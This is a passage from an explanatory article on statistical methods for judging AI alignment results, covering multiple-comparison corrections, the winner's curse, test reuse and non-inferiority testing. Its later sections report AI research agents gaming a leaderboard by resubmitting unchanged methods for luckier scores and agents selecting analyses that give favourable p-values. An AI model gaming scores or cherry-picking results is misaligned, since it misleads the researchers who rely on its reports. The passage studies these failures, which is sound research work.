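| 8 | 0.120 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
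| 9 | 0.340 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.710 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Seven results are significant without a correction. Two remain significant with Bonferroni, three with Holm and six with Benjamini-Hochberg. The fourth-smallest p-value exceeds its own Benjamini-Hochberg limit, but it is still significant under that method because the sixth-smallest is within its limit.

Holm is usually the better choice for a paper's main claims, since it has every advantage of Bonferroni except simplicity. Benjamini-Hochberg suits screening, for example when a team is choosing which of thirty variants to give more training runs and can tolerate a few that turn out not to work. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) compared the corrections on data with planted effects. Holm flagged almost the same results as Bonferroni, while Benjamini-Hochberg found more of the planted effects but also produced many more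 false positives.

All three can be stricter than necessary when the tests are strongly correlated. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns against using Bonferroni by habit when the comparisons share test items. A permutation test can account for the correlation. It randomly swaps the two models' answers to each question, records the largest gap, and repeats this thousands of times. It then checks how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one.

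### The claim decides the correction

The same ten p-values can support one claim about the method and fail to support another. The claim that the method is better on at least one benchmark needs a correction, because a false positive on any of the ten tests could make it look true. Multiplying the smallest p-value by ten gives 0.01, so the results still support the claim after correction, but it is a weak claim that few readers would care about.

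The claim that a method is better on every benchmark requires every test to pass at the 5% level, but it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. If the claim is false, the method doesn't help on at least one benchmark, and the test on that benchmark has at most a 5% chance of passing. However, requiring every test to pass results in low power. A method that helps on all ten benchmarks, with an 80% chance of detection on each, would pass ten independent tests only 11% of the time. The invented method fails this requirement because of its p-value of 0.71.

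Checking whether a method is better on average is a single test, provided that the team chose the benchmarks and their weights beforehand. Forthright's variant B beats the baseline by 0.64 points on average. If each benchmark has a paired standard error of 1.55 points, as truthfulness does with 61 disagreements, the standard error of the average is $1.55/\sqrt{10}=0.49$ points and p is about 0.19. If the team had picked variant B because its average was the best of three, it would also need to correct for three tests.

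Many papers claim something in between, such as "better on seven of ten benchmarks". Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, adapted a method for such claims from medical and genetic statistics. To test whether a method is better on at least $u$ of $N$ datasets, they take the $u$-th smallest p-value and calculate

$$p^{u/N}=(N-u+1)\,p_{(u)}$$

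They then report the largest $u$ for which this value and the values for all smaller $u$ are at most 0.05. The invented p-values give 0.010, 0.036, 0.048 and 0.147 for $u$ from 1 to 4. The team can therefore claim an improvement on at least three benchmarks, and Holm's correction identifies which three.

If the datasets are independent, Dror and colleagues recommend a more powerful version based on Fisher's method, which combines the evidence from the $u$-th smallest p-value and all the larger ones. For the invented results, it supports an improvement on at least six benchmarks but doesn't show which ones. This version is useful when a method has a small, consistent advantage. For example, in a comparison of two parsers (programs that analyse the grammar of sentences), one parser scored higher in all seven genres of text. The difference was significant in only two genres before correction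 and one after correction, but Fisher's version supported an improvement in at least five.

The extra power of Fisher's version depends on the datasets being independent. Dror and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with no real differences, two thirds of them correlated. Counting the uncorrected significant results led to a false claim in 94% of runs, compared with 23% for Fisher's version and just under 5% for the Bonferroni version. Alignment benchmarks that share a trained model are not independent, so the Bonferroni version is safer for them.

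The correction made a large difference on real data too. A comparison of two programs for labelling parts of speech found significant differences in 11 of 23 languages before correction and six after. Each program was better in three of those six languages, so the total counts differences in either direction. A team that wants to count only its own wins needs one-sided tests like those in the invented example.

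### Testing across benchmarks instead of within them

In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) asks whether one method generally beats another, and treats each dataset as a single observation. He examined five years of papers from a leading machine learning conference and found that between a quarter and a half of the relevant ones used a statistical procedure to compare methods. Only a few papers each year used a Bonferroni correction.

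He dislikes averages because a point on one dataset may not be worth the same as a point on another, and a single extreme result can dominate. To compare two methods, he recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the wins and losses separately. The ranks of variant B's wins over the baseline add up to 42.5 and those of its losses to 12.5. With ten benchmarks, the smaller sum must be 8 or less to be significant at the 5% level, so this difference is not significant. The sign test, which only counts wins, is weaker. It would require nine wins out of ten, and variant B has six.

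For more than two methods, Demšar recommends the Friedman test. It ranks all $k$ methods on each of $N$ datasets and checks whether their average ranks $R_j$ differ more than chance would explain:

$$\chi^2_F=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_j R_j^2-\frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

In the Forthright paper, the average ranks are 2.8 for the baseline, 2.7 for A, 2.1 for B and 2.4 for C. The statistic is 1.8, far below the roughly 7.8 needed for significance, so the ranks give no good evidence that the four models differ.

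If the Friedman test is significant, the next step is to find out which methods differ, and the answer can depend heavily on how many comparisons are made. Demšar tested a program that builds decision trees on 14 datasets, with its default settings and with three kinds of tuning. When he compared all six pairs, no difference was significant at the 5% level. When he compared only the tuned versions with the default, one improvement was significant under the Bonferroni correction and two under Holm's. A team that only wants to know whether its variants beat the baseline doesn't need to correct for comparisons between the variants, as long as it chose its comparisons before seeing the data.

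Demšar also argues against counting only the significant wins. If one algorithm beat another on all of 1,000 independent datasets, chance would be an implausible explanation, even if no single win was significant. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* reanalyses a less extreme case, in which 25 models were tested on school mathematics problems and on rewritten versions of them. When each model was analysed separately, three did significantly worse on the rewritten problems and one did better. A Wilcoxon test on the largest model from each of seven families gave p = 0.047, and the same test on the smallest models gave p = 0.078, which is weak evidence of a general decline. Each test used seven models instead of all 25 because related models are not independent observations.

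Alignment papers have a similar problem when all their benchmark scores come from one trained model. A lucky training seed could raise variant B's scores on several benchmarks at once, and a test that treats those scores as ten independent observations would give a p-value that is too small.

### Which tests belong to the family?

If the Forthright team also used two scoring rules per benchmark and saved five checkpoints (copies of the model from different stages of training), it would have 300 comparisons instead of thirty. The Bonferroni correction would then require a p-value below 0.00017. That limit would be much too strict, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model. But if the team used the test scores to pick the best checkpoint, leaving the checkpoints out of the count would be too lenient.

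*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers a good rule: tests belong to the same family if the researchers could have picked the best result from among them. So the family includes any variant, metric or checkpoint that might have been the headline result. If the team committed beforehand to the final checkpoint and one scoring rule, the other checkpoints and scoring rules don't count. A main hypothesis that the researchers fixed in advance is also exempt, because they didn't select it from several.

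A correction for multiple comparisons should count every comparison that could have been the headline result, including those the paper leaves out. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, did this with the scores of nine models on the roughly 14,000 questions of MMLU. He corrected for all 36 pairs of models, although he was mainly interested in the eight pairs next to each other in the ranking. Three of those eight gaps were not significant. He had no results for individual questions, so he couldn't use paired tests, which might have found more differences.

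In this case, Holm's limits for the last three gaps were the same as they would have been in a family of eight, because the other 33 gaps all passed easily. Bonferroni would have made every limit more than four times stricter. When most of the effects in a family are obvious, the family's exact size matters much less under Holm.

Borderline results still depend on the choice of analysis. In Mandujano Reyes's comparison of six models on 1,497 questions, five of 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three after it. One of those three was no longer significant under another reasonable statistical model, where its p-value was 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033. It would be silly to let such a small difference decide whether the pair counts as a discovery.

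Researchers can also divide a large set of tests into smaller families. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) treats 2,496 tests as 16 families of 156, one for each combination of model and domain. This relaxes the Bonferroni limit from 0.00002 to 0.00032. But each family then has its own 5% error rate, so the chance of a false positive somewhere in the paper could reach 56% if the families were independent. Dividing the tests this way is reasonable if each family answers a separate question, but not if researchers pick out the most striking of the 16 answers for the abstract.

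*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of safety filters for AI models, corrects for multiple comparisons within each research question, not across the whole paper. It also prints the uncorrected p-values so that readers who would group the tests differently can apply their own correction. Even a plan written in advance can leave it unclear how to count the tests. The plan for *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) didn't specify whether one hypothesis counted as a single test or as one test per dataset. The correction changed none of the planned conclusions.

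### The case against correction

The best-known objection comes from epidemiology. Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, argues that corrections reduce false positives only by making researchers miss more real effects. He also objects to the "universal null hypothesis", his term for the idea that chance is the first explanation to consider for everything. In his view, science assumes that nature follows regular laws, and researchers shouldn't penalize themselves for exploring leads that may turn out to be wrong.

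Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces statistical power. A test with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level has a 50% chance at the Bonferroni threshold for ten tests, and 37% at the threshold for thirty. To get back to 80% with ten tests, a team would need about 70% more questions, assuming the choice of questions is the only source of noise.

The objection to the universal null is weaker. Frane replies that Bonferroni and similar corrections limit false positives even when only some of the effects are absent, so researchers can use them without believing that all of the effects are absent. Rothman's defence of exploration seems right for a team deciding what to try next. It is less persuasive for a paper that recommends a method to others, who will spend money on it and may rely on it for safety.

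Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, accepts that "at least one" claims need a correction, but says that researchers often correct their tests and then draw a separate conclusion about each hypothesis. Each of those conclusions rests on one test with a 5% error rate, and running other tests doesn't change that rate. On this view, if a team set out to test truthfulness and also measured mathematics, the truthfulness result needs no correction.

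Rubin's logic holds for claims that researchers chose before seeing the results, but it doesn't protect readers who see only the successes. Suppose researchers test 100 variants, ten of which work, and each test has a 50% chance of detecting a variant that works. They can expect five true positives and 4.5 false ones, so nearly half of the significant results would be false even though each test kept its 5% false positive rate. A team that features truthfulness because it had the smallest p-value has in effect made an "at least one" claim, however the abstract is worded.

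Corrections also matter little when the effects are large. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO, reports 21 comparisons with p-values all below 0.0001, while the Bonferroni limit was 0.0024. Any of the usual corrections would leave that result unchanged. However, a correction only accounts for the noise that the p-values measure. If the p-values cover the choice of questions but not the training seed, a result from a lucky training run can pass any correction.

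### Shrinking the estimates instead

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, reject the usual framing because they rarely believe that an effect is exactly zero. They worry less about false positives than about getting an effect's direction or size wrong. They recommend a hierarchical model, which estimates all the effects together and assumes that they come from a common distribution. This model pulls the estimates towards their average, especially the noisiest ones, whereas corrections for multiple comparisons leave the estimates unchanged and require stronger evidence.

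If the observed gain on benchmark $j$ is $y_j$ with standard error $s$, and the true gains vary around an average $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$, the best estimate of the true gain is

$$\hat\theta_j=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(y_j-\mu)$$

Variant B's average gain $\mu$ is 0.64 points, and $s$ is again 1.55. We can estimate $\tau$ from how much the ten gains differ. Their variance is 1.71, which is less than the $1.55^2=2.40$ or so that noise from the questions alone would produce, so the simplest estimate of $\tau$ is zero. The best guess for the gain in truthfulness is then 0.6 points, the same as for every other benchmark, rather than the 3.4 in the abstract.

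Ten benchmarks give only a rough estimate of $\tau$, so it is worth trying other values. All entries are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Observed gain | $\tau=0$ | $\tau=1$ | $\tau=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers | 3.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Helpfulness | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 |

With $\tau=1$ and the average treated as known, the 95% interval for truthfulness runs from about −0.2 to 3.1 points. Shrinkage also counteracts the upward bias in a score that a team reports because it was the highest. Correcting the p-values does not reduce that bias.

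Gelman and colleagues tested hierarchical modeling in simulations based on a study of exam coaching at eight schools, where the true differences between schools were small compared with the noise. Ordinary tests found at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of the simulations, and 63% of the significant differences had the right direction. The hierarchical model found at least one in 5% of the simulations, and 89% of its significant differences had the right direction. When real differences are large, the model shrinks the estimates very little. In a comparison of mathematics scores across American states, the model supported more confident claims than a false discovery rate correction did.

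"Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons" allows for exceptions. One of its examples is a study that found more daughters among the children of very attractive parents. According to the paper, the researcher could have made about 20 comparisons, and real differences in sex ratios tend to be tiny, so in such a case a classical correction "may not be such a bad idea". Alignment methods are sometimes in the same position, since a small change to an existing training method may well have almost no effect.

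Demšar later coauthored *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016), which proposed a hierarchical model that analyses two methods' results on many datasets together. The model gives the probability that one method is better and the probability that the two are equivalent in practice. The protection comes from pooling the results, not from using Bayesian statistics. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) notes that it is still unclear how to handle many separate Bayesian comparisons without a hierarchical model. The 87% probability that variant B is more truthful lacks this protection because it was calculated from the truthfulness questions alone.

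Pooling works well only if the effects are similar enough to share an average. The team designed Forthright to make models more truthful, so they had reason to expect a larger gain on truthfulness than on mathematics, and pulling both towards one average could hide a real success. The team can allow for this by giving honesty benchmarks and general ability benchmarks different averages in the statistical model, preferably deciding to do so before seeing the scores. With only one run per variant, the team also can't distinguish a good method from a lucky training run, because a lucky seed that raises every score also raises the average towards which the model shrinks them. With several runs per variant, the team can add the seed to the model as another source of variation.

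## How much does reporting the best of many attempts inflate a gain?

When a team tries several methods and reports the highest score, that score is too high on average, because luck helped make it the highest. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. It affects the Forthright abstract, which reports an average gain of 1.6 points using the best variant on each benchmark. If all four models were equally good, noise from the choice of questions alone would produce an average gain of about 0.9 points when reported this way.

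### The best of several equally good methods

Suppose a team tests $k$ equally good methods, and the noise in each score is independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest score will exceed the true one by $\sigma e_k$ on average, where

$$e_k=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,k\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is the normal density and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a normal variable falls below $x$. For $x$ to be the highest score, one of the $k$ methods must score $x$ and the other $k-1$ must score lower. The last column of the table assumes noise of 2 percentage points, about the standard error of a score of 70% on 500 questions.

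| Methods tried | $e_k$ | Apparent gain from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| 150 | 2.65 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5 |

The bias grows slowly after the first few attempts, so the first ten methods add more bias than the next 140. An ordinary error bar doesn't show this bias, because it is centred on the inflated score. If all the methods are equally good, a 95% interval around the best score contains the true score 78% of the time with ten methods and about 2% of the time with 150.

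If all methods are tested on the same questions, some of the noise is shared and doesn't affect which method scores highest. When the noise in any two scores has correlation $\rho$, the inflation relative to the other methods is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated a search among identical candidates on 500 shared questions. The best score was 1.5 points too high on average with three candidates and 4.0 points too high with fifty. They also compared a team that tried fifty candidates with a team that tried three, where all the candidates were equally good. The team that tried fifty reported the higher score in 94% of the simulations.

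Reporting the best of many attempts makes an undertuned baseline even more misleading. If a team tries fifty versions of its own method and three of the baseline, its method would usually get the higher score even if tuning made no real difference to either.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote on models' answers, before releasing Llama 4. A few companies could test many variants this way and publish only the best score. The best of 27 equally good variants would score about two standard deviations too high.

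### Real differences reduce the bias

Equally good methods are the worst case. Suppose instead that the methods' true gains over the baseline vary around zero with standard deviation $\tau$, and that the noise in each score has standard deviation $s$. The expected gain of the top-scoring method is then

$$e_k\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2},\qquad\text{of which the fraction}\quad\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\quad\text{is real.}$$

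A hierarchical model uses the same fraction to shrink its estimates. The next table shows the best of 150 methods with noise of 2 points.

| Spread of true gains ($\tau$) | Apparent gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 12.3 |

When the methods differ a lot, the winner is usually one of the better ones, and luck adds only a little to its score. Trying more methods also leads to a better winner. With $\tau=2$, the top scorer among 150 methods has a real gain of 3.7 points, compared with 2.2 for the top scorer among ten. The winner's curse is therefore a reason to measure the winner again rather than to try fewer methods.

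On real leaderboards, the bias is usually far below the worst case. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated it in *SOTA or Luck?* by drawing thousands of smaller task sets from each benchmark and re-ranking the models on each. They measured how far the winner's score on a small set exceeded its score on the full benchmark, then scaled the excess down to match the full number of tasks. They used smaller sets because the standard bootstrap can fail when models are nearly tied.

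SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, had 173 models on its leaderboard, with two tied for first at 79.2%. If all 173 had been equally good, with independent noise in their scores, the top score would have been almost five points too high. Xu and colleagues estimated that it was only 0.9 points too high, because most of the models were too weak to compete for first place. That is still larger than seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's record score in 2025.

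Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The top model's score was off by 2.38 points on average before the adjustment and 0.73 points after it.

### A search through about 150 methods

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods against ten alignment failures. These included deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Five agents, all running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly went through the same steps:

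1. Read the literature and the results so far, and choose a method.
2. Write a description of the method, which the agent can't change once results arrive.
3. Train a small open model with the method for about 30 minutes.
4. Submit the model to a separate program, which tests it on three to five benchmarks and posts the score on a shared leaderboard.

The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test questions. For each benchmark, the program calculated the share of headroom (the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one) that the method closed. The leaderboard score was the geometric mean of these shares. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

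The benchmarks had around 200 questions on average, so the scores were noisy. For a model that gets 60% right on 200 questions, the standard error is 3.5 points, or 9% of the remaining headroom. The geometric mean gives some protection, because a method scores zero unless it improves on every benchmark. With three benchmarks and independent noise, a useless method has a one-in-eight chance of doing that by luck, so about 19 of 150 useless methods would still get a positive score.

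Chen and colleagues compared the agents' methods with 30 ideas from 28 researchers experienced in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had proposed ideas. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores and therefore "biased upwards". There were only about four human ideas per failure, each trained with three seeds, so there was much less chance of a high score by luck. The human researchers also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

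The stronger evidence comes from a benchmark that Chen and colleagues withheld from the agents for each failure. For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this held-out benchmark. If the methods did nothing, there would be about a one in a thousand chance of ten wins out of ten. The winner's curse can't explain this result, because nobody used the held-out scores to choose the top method. However, an untrained model is easier to beat than a standard safety method.

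Chen and colleagues then took the leading methods for each failure and picked the one that scored highest on the held-out benchmark for further testing. The chosen method's held-out score was therefore itself the best of several, although the bias from choosing among three is only about 0.85 standard deviations.

Chen and colleagues also tested the chosen methods with Petri, an auditing tool they hadn't used for any choice in these searches. In Petri, one AI model converses with another and tries to provoke bad behaviour, and a judge rates the worst of it from 1 to 10. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length. They also kept their held-out gains when the team applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, which meant training again from the start.

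### How much of the search's progress carries over?

A high score on the benchmarks used in the search may not carry over to other benchmarks, even when luck contributed little to the score. In one experiment, the agents used only one benchmark while trying to reduce prompt injection (getting a model to follow instructions hidden in the data it processes). The best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks.

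Luck alone is very unlikely to produce a gain of 70.9%, so the method would probably do well on new questions from the same benchmark. It seems to have learned something specific to that benchmark's format.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with jailbreaks. Each of three eight-agent teams worked with a different benchmark, and the typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the headroom on that benchmark, depending on the team. Each team's winning method made almost no difference, on average, on the refusal benchmarks the team hadn't used. New questions from the same benchmark are enough to reveal a lucky score, but finding out whether a method works only on that benchmark requires testing it on others.

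Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard for two failures. Lower Petri scores are safer.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods ranked near the middle did about as well in the audit as the winners. The winner's curse would produce this pattern if the methods in the top half were nearly tied and luck decided their order. Chen and colleagues suggest other explanations: the benchmarks might be unable to measure further improvement, small models might have little room left to improve, or progress might continue too slowly to be visible with four methods per failure. The bottom row of a leaderboard can also mislead. The deception method there had a positive score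 but left the model worse than no training did.

Some agents tried to exploit the noise. Chen and colleagues had a monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts and excluded 39 (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. One of these agents called it "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", which accurately describes the case $\tau=0$. Only one flagged attempt, a rerun of a method that already worked well, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

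Catching these agents doesn't remove the winner's curse, because the best score in an honest search is also partly luck. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used the same basic approach. Submitting many slight variations of one method gives nearly as many chances of a lucky score as resubmitting the same one.

### Correcting for the choice of a winner

If several models are nearly tied, a leaderboard can report all the plausible winners instead of one. *The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) does this with a technique called multiple comparisons with the best. The technique resamples the questions many times, keeping all the models' answers to each question together, to estimate how large a gap chance could create between any model and the best one. It then removes models that trail the leader by more than that. The remaining models form a confidence set, which should contain the true best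 model at least 95% of the time.

The paper tested the technique on data designed to resemble six tasks from a public leaderboard. Depending on the task, the model with the highest score was truly the best 0% to 58% of the time. The 95% confidence sets contained 8 to 35 models. If the Forthright team ranked the baseline and the three variants by average score, the set would contain all four, because the averages differ by at most 0.64 points.

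If twenty models are almost equally good, choosing the second best instead of the best hardly matters to a user. It matters more when a paper uses the ranking as evidence that one training method is better than another. With enough data, confidence sets can be small. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), which uses a different correction, could identify a single best model on Chatbot Arena.

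A confidence set doesn't say how good the winner is. The usual way to find out is to choose the winner with some questions and score it with others, but one random split can be unlucky and leaves fewer questions for each purpose. Zhang and colleagues propose a procedure called SIREN for systems that someone has tuned, for example by searching for a good prompt:

1. Finish the search and fix a shortlist of candidates.
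2. Take questions that the search didn't use and split them randomly in half.
3. Use one half to give each candidate a weight, with higher weights for higher scores.
4. Score the candidates on the other half and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat with other random splits and average the results.

SIREN uses weights instead of picking a single winner because the winner can change abruptly from one split to the next. In simulations with two candidates, intervals based on a single winner contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time when one candidate was slightly better. With weights, the intervals contained it 93.7% to 96.0% of the time.

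The weights also change what SIREN measures. Zhang and colleagues tested it on mathematics and law questions with eleven open models, and reported that the winner scored 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method. That gap overstates the effect of luck. With their settings, a candidate that scored 40% got only about 5% more weight than one that scored 35%, so the reference value is close to the shortlist's average, whereas most teams would use the best candidate.

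Zhang and colleagues also repeatedly chose a single winner on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, which allows a fairer comparison. The winner's score on all the questions was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than the average held-out score across these splits. Even this gap slightly overstates the effect of luck, because a team that chooses with half the questions will sometimes pick a worse candidate.

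These corrections account for noise from the questions but not from the training seed. If variant B won because of a lucky seed, users of that trained model will still benefit, but another team that trains its own model with variant B will get a smaller gain on average. A paper that recommends a training method should therefore retrain the winner with several new seeds and test it on questions that weren't used to choose it. This adds only a few training runs to a search that already covered 150 methods.

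### Reusing the same test set

The formula for $e_k$ assumes that each attempt is independent of earlier results. Researchers usually look at a score before deciding what to try next, and this can make the bias much larger. Suppose someone submits 150 sets of random guesses on a test of 500 yes-or-no questions. The best set will score about 56%. If they then reverse the answers in every set that scored below 50% and answer each question by majority vote among the 150 sets, the vote will score about 67%, because it combines each set's slight advantage on this particular test. It would still score 50% on new questions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a version of this attack.

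*The reusable holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) showed that an ordinary analysis can inflate a score even when no one is trying to game the test. In its simulation, the labels were random, so no model could be expected to be right more than half the time on new data. An analyst who used the held-out data to help choose variables got an accuracy of over 60% on those same data.

Their remedy limits what the analyst learns. It compares each result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, the analyst sees only the training result; otherwise, the analyst sees the held-out result with random noise added.

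Evidence from image recognition is more reassuring. By 2019, researchers had spent years reusing the test images of ImageNet, a benchmark for recognizing objects in photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new images by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new images, but their ranking barely changed, and models with higher scores on the old images tended to lose slightly less. If researchers had been fitting models to quirks of the old test set, the best models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues found little sign of overfitting from reuse and concluded that the new images were probably a little harder.

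This result should not reassure alignment researchers much, because ImageNet is so large. The reused test set has 50,000 images, so the standard error of a 75% score is about 0.2 points. The best of 1,000 equally good models would score only about 0.6 points too high, compared with about 6.3 points on a benchmark of 500 questions. ImageNet models also improved by tens of points over the years, while many claimed improvements in alignment are only a few points. The result does show that a large benchmark can remain useful after years of reuse when real progress is fast.

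### Do AI research agents select favourable results?

AI agents can try many more analyses than a person can, so any tendency to prefer good results could do more damage. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from a single test run without selection. The rate was 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 88% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Asking for a compelling finding encouraged selection, so these rates may not apply to an agent with a precise question and a fixed analysis plan.

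Agents have one advantage over human researchers here, because anyone can reset them and run them again. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on many subsamples of the data and check whether it chooses the same analysis more often when that analysis gives a low p-value. If there is no real effect, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a p-value of $t$ or lower among the analyses that the agent selects:

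$$P(p\le t\mid\text{selected})=\frac{P(\text{selected}\mid p\le t)}{P(\text{selected})}\;t=\lambda t$$

The corrected p-value is the original multiplied by $\lambda$, which is how many times as likely an agent is to select an analysis when the result is favourable. If $\lambda=2.4$, a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.07. An agent that ignores the results when choosing its analysis has $\lambda=1$, so its p-value needs no correction. In simulations, the correction brought the false positive rate close to 5%.

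Gunsilius and colleagues asked agents for the most statistically compelling result in real data, a well-known dataset on the minimum wage. GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when that analysis looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time.

In another dataset, GPT-6 Luna tried to limit its search but still chose an analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Some agents corrected their p-values for multiple comparisons, but this didn't solve the problem because they had chosen which comparisons to count after seeing the data.

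Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two older systems that carry out whole machine learning projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They found no evidence that either system deliberately chose flattering metrics or looked at the test data during training. Agent Laboratory didn't favour easy benchmarks either. In 82% of the runs in which it chose benchmarks, it took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2 did favour easy benchmarks when it could see the best published scores, making 47% of its choices from the easiest group, compared with 18% when it couldn't see those scores.

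The systems showed the clearest bias when choosing which experiment to report. Luo and colleagues gave each system five completed experiments and swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. Both systems tended to favour experiments with high test scores, even when the other results were weak. This was caused by a design flaw that let the part of each system that ranked the experiments see the test scores. Chen and colleagues' agents could also see their benchmark scores, but they could not see the held-out scores.

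Selection of this kind is hard to spot in a finished paper. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for these problems in AI-generated research. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, no better than guessing, and 74% when it could also read the code and experiment logs.

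## How can a paper show that a method does no harm elsewhere?

Training a model to be safer can make it worse at other things, an effect researchers call the alignment tax. Papers that propose an alignment method therefore often also claim that the model kept its general abilities. The usual evidence is that scores barely changed, or that a drop was not statistically significant.

*Bioalignment* (2026), which trains models to be better disposed toward biological systems, reports that five standard benchmarks stayed "well within ±2.5%" of their starting scores, although one fell by 2.4 points. In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026), safety training lowered a model's MMLU score by 0.39 points, which the paper attributes to "normal variance". It cites another safety method whose changes ranged from −0.08 to +1.79 points, but −0.39 is below that range. Both drops are small and may well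 be harmless, but a small or non-significant drop doesn't show how large a loss the test could have missed.

### Why "no significant loss" is weak evidence

Suppose a model gets 70% of 500 questions right before alignment training and 68% after. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the change is 2.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from −7.7 to +3.7 points. The p-value is 0.49, so the team can truthfully report no significant loss, but the data are also compatible with a loss of more than seven points.

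A small test will probably find no significant loss even when the method does harm. If the true loss is 4 points, an unpaired test will miss it 73% of the time with 500 questions and 91% of the time with 100. A high bar for significance protects readers from noise when a paper claims a gain, but when a paper claims no harm, it favors teams that run smaller tests.

Psychologists faced the same problem during their replication crisis, when they wanted failed replications to count as evidence. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives the example of Daryl Bem's studies, which seemed to show that people could predict the future. A non-significant replication doesn't refute such a study, because the replication may have been too small to detect the effect. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) recommended testing whether an effect is smaller than the smallest one that would matter.

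### Reversing the burden of proof

Drug regulators have long used tests that assume harm until the data rule it out. A non-inferiority test checks that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a margin, the largest loss that people are willing to ignore. For an alignment method, it works like this:

1. Before testing, choose a margin $\varepsilon$.
2. Measure the change in score, $d$, and its standard error.
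3. Assume that the true loss is at least $\varepsilon$, and calculate how far the result is from that assumption:

$$z_{\text{loss}}=\frac{d+\varepsilon}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

4. If $z_{\text{loss}}$ is above 1.645, reject the assumption at the 5% level and conclude that any loss is smaller than the margin.

An equivalence test also rules out a gain as large as the margin. The standard version, called two one-sided tests or TOST, adds a second calculation:

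$$z_{\text{gain}}=\frac{d-\varepsilon}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

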